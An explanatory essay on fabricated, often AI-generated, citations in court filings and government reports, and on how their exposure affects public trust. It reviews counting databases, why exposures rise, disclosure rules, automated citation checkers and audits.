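Some research finds that people react less to repeated wrongdoing. Vanderbilt University (2023) describes experiments in which people rated corporate misconduct as less unethical if they had already seen the headline about it. Niskanen Center's *Why scandals don't add up to damage candidates* (2023) reports Mandi Bates Bailey's finding that several scandals hurt a candidate no more than one does.

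Neither result shows that trust recovers. The Vanderbilt researchers repeated the same headlines, whereas each exposure of a faulty document is a new event. Readers could also be less shocked by a tenth invented source because they now expect ministries to invent them. The political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus makes a similar argument in *Voters shrug off scandals, paying a price in lost trust* (2026), which says that American politicians survive scandals that would once have ended their careers, but that the public trusts the system less.

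Overall, the evidence suggests that people form a belief early and then change it little, at least when the failures are minor and similar. It does not establish this for official documents, because no study seems to have shown people a series of fabricated reports and measured their trust after each one.

### Counting fabricated citations

Readers' conclusions from a series of exposures also depend on how fast it seems to be growing. Courts offer the best record because judges often describe fabricated citations in their decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects these decisions from around the world. His database held 712 decisions when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that about 90% of them dated from 2025. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the total had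 passed 2,000 by November 2026.

Very few of these cases involve official documents. Vaquill AI, a legal technology company, counted 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. The remaining 20 or so include judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives an earlier count of 16 judges among 1,345 incidents as of April 2026. The "lawyer" category may include government lawyers, so the true number of official documents is probably somewhat higher.

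Nobody appears to keep a similar database for government reports. Journalists, MPs and opposing lawyers have exposed at least nine faulty reports, policies and notices since May 2025, but that is too few to reveal a trend. A headline about 2,000 fake citations in court would therefore be a poor guide to whether ministries are getting worse. In many of the court decisions, a judge or the opposing side caught the fake, which is a reason to trust the ruling that followed.

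### Why the count rises

More checking can raise the number of exposures even as fabrication becomes rarer. If the share of faulty briefs halved but opponents checked six times as many briefs, they would expose three times as many faulty ones.

People are searching harder for fake citations. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, offers free tools for checking citations against court records. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he has built an automated checker from his database. He also cautions that the database covers only fake citations that courts have dealt with. It therefore omits fakes that nobody notices and those that lawyers withdraw before a judge mentions them.

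Totals also depend on what people count. Barrister Matthew Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* listed 76 entries in early September 2026, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* listed 100 by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases for the whole year in published judgments from England and Wales. Lee added almost that many in eight weeks. The Bureau included other misuses of AI, such as a police officer asking Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep, while Lee covers the whole of the UK and includes suspected and disputed cases.

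Some of the growth is probably real. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a study of about 2.8 million American federal civil cases, found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% to 16.94% once generative AI was widely available. If these plaintiffs submitted fake citations at a constant rate, that rise alone would increase the number of their fakes by about half.

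Newer models did not steadily solve the problem either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which creates more chances for error.

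### When nobody knows whether AI was responsible

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations properly and could not explain where they came from, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and referred her for possible discipline, but did not decide how the citations had got into the brief.

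Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) pointed out that a public tracker of AI failures nevertheless listed the case, although the tracker's rules exclude judgments that don't establish the origin of a false citation. Lawyers occasionally cited nonexistent cases long before ChatGPT, and Liu and colleagues mention an example from 2009. Counting every false citation as AI-generated therefore inflates the total. But accepting every denial would make the total too low, because people accused of careless AI use have a reason to deny it. West Midlands Police, for example, denied using AI before admitting it.

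Whether the fake cases in a brief came from AI or a person hardly matters to someone deciding whether to believe it, because the cases don't exist either way. The source matters more for trust in other offices. If readers generalise from one AI system to others, wrongly blaming AI for a human error could make them doubt offices whose only connection to the case is that they use AI.

### Why trust surveys can't isolate these incidents

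Surveys of trust in government, courts and official statistics can't show the effect of these exposures. They miss the reactions of the few people who heard the news, and people had many other reasons to gain or lose trust over the same period.

The government scored low in the 2025 Dutch survey, but none of the best-known exposures involved a Dutch ministry, so the low score must have other causes. If a South African or Canadian survey found a similar score, nobody could tell how much invented sources had contributed to it.

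Britain's statistics office made errors in 2025 that involved no fabricated sources, and these would more likely explain any later fall in trust in official statistics than exposures of AI-fabricated content would. Trust in courts could fall among some people because they hear about fake citations and rise among others because they hear about judges catching them, and an average would hide both changes.

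Comparing provinces would be more useful than tracking a national average. If trust in provincial reports fell in Newfoundland and Labrador but not in a similar province without an exposure, the invented sources would be a plausible cause. To make this comparison, researchers would need surveys from before September 2025 that asked the same questions in both provinces.

### Declaring the use of AI

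Newfoundland and Labrador requires bidders to declare any planned use of AI, which helps officials decide what to check. The public learns nothing from the declaration unless the province publishes it with the report.

A declaration of planned AI use can also omit the use that later causes problems, as Deloitte's agreement with Australia's employment department did. A better clause would require the contractor to report, when it delivers the work, what AI it used and for which parts.

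Courts have tried similar rules. American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, some banning it in filings and others requiring lawyers to disclose it, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed, but did not adopt, a rule requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output (wording quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad*, 2026). The number of known cases has continued to grow, but people are also searching harder for them, so the increase doesn't show that the orders failed.

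Researchers have found that AI labels often make readers slightly more doubtful of the labelled text. Nobody seems to have tested whether a disclosure clause in a contract changes trust in the reports that follow.

### Checking citations automatically

A ministry can use software to check before publication whether each source exists. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI checks legal citations by planting errors in extracts from real briefs and adding some false AI-written case summaries. About a quarter of the 4,499 citations were faulty. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the faults. It reliably detected cases that did not exist, but found only 52.8% of wrong page references.

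False alarms were a bigger problem. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of faults it caught with the share of its warnings that were correct, was 55.0%. If both figures cover the same citations, only about 41% of its warnings were correct. That share would be even lower for ordinary government reports, where faults are presumably rarer. Some apparent false alarms may have been real mistakes, since the system also found errors in briefs written before language models were common. Newer models may do better, but a person still has to check what the software flags.

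A published check would show readers that the sources exist, which rules out the most embarrassing fault. The sources might still not support the argument, which was the deeper problem with the American grant notices. No study appears to have tested whether people trust an official document more after software has checked its references.

### Naming the person who checked

A ministry could print the name of the official who checked a report's sources. Readers would then know whom to ask, and the official would have a strong reason to check carefully. If three reports were later exposed as faulty and all named the same reviewer, readers would have good reason to doubt that person's other work and less reason to doubt a colleague's.

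A reviewer's name shows who is responsible but not how carefully they checked. The lawyer in *State v. Smith* was responsible for her brief but did not check it properly. The statement should therefore specify what the reviewer did, for example that she opened all 67 sources and compared each with the sentence it supports.

The closest test of the effect on trust is the Ohio experiment on human oversight, but it did not name the person responsible.

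### Publishing how often checks find a fault

Regular audits would affect a careful reader's trust the most, because they show how many documents were sound. Suppose auditors pick 300 of a department's documents at random and find no fabricated sources. If 1% of all its documents contained them, the auditors would have only about a 5% chance of finding none, so the true share is probably below 1%. News stories can't support that conclusion, however many or few appear.

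The share of faulty documents in a random audit also shows whether exposures are rising because there are more faults or because people are searching more. If auditors concentrate on reports that have already drawn complaints, that share will greatly overstate how common faults are.

We don't know whether publishing these rates would raise trust. Bad results could lower it, as China's anti-corruption campaign did. Good results may not reassure people any more than notices that misinformation is rare do.
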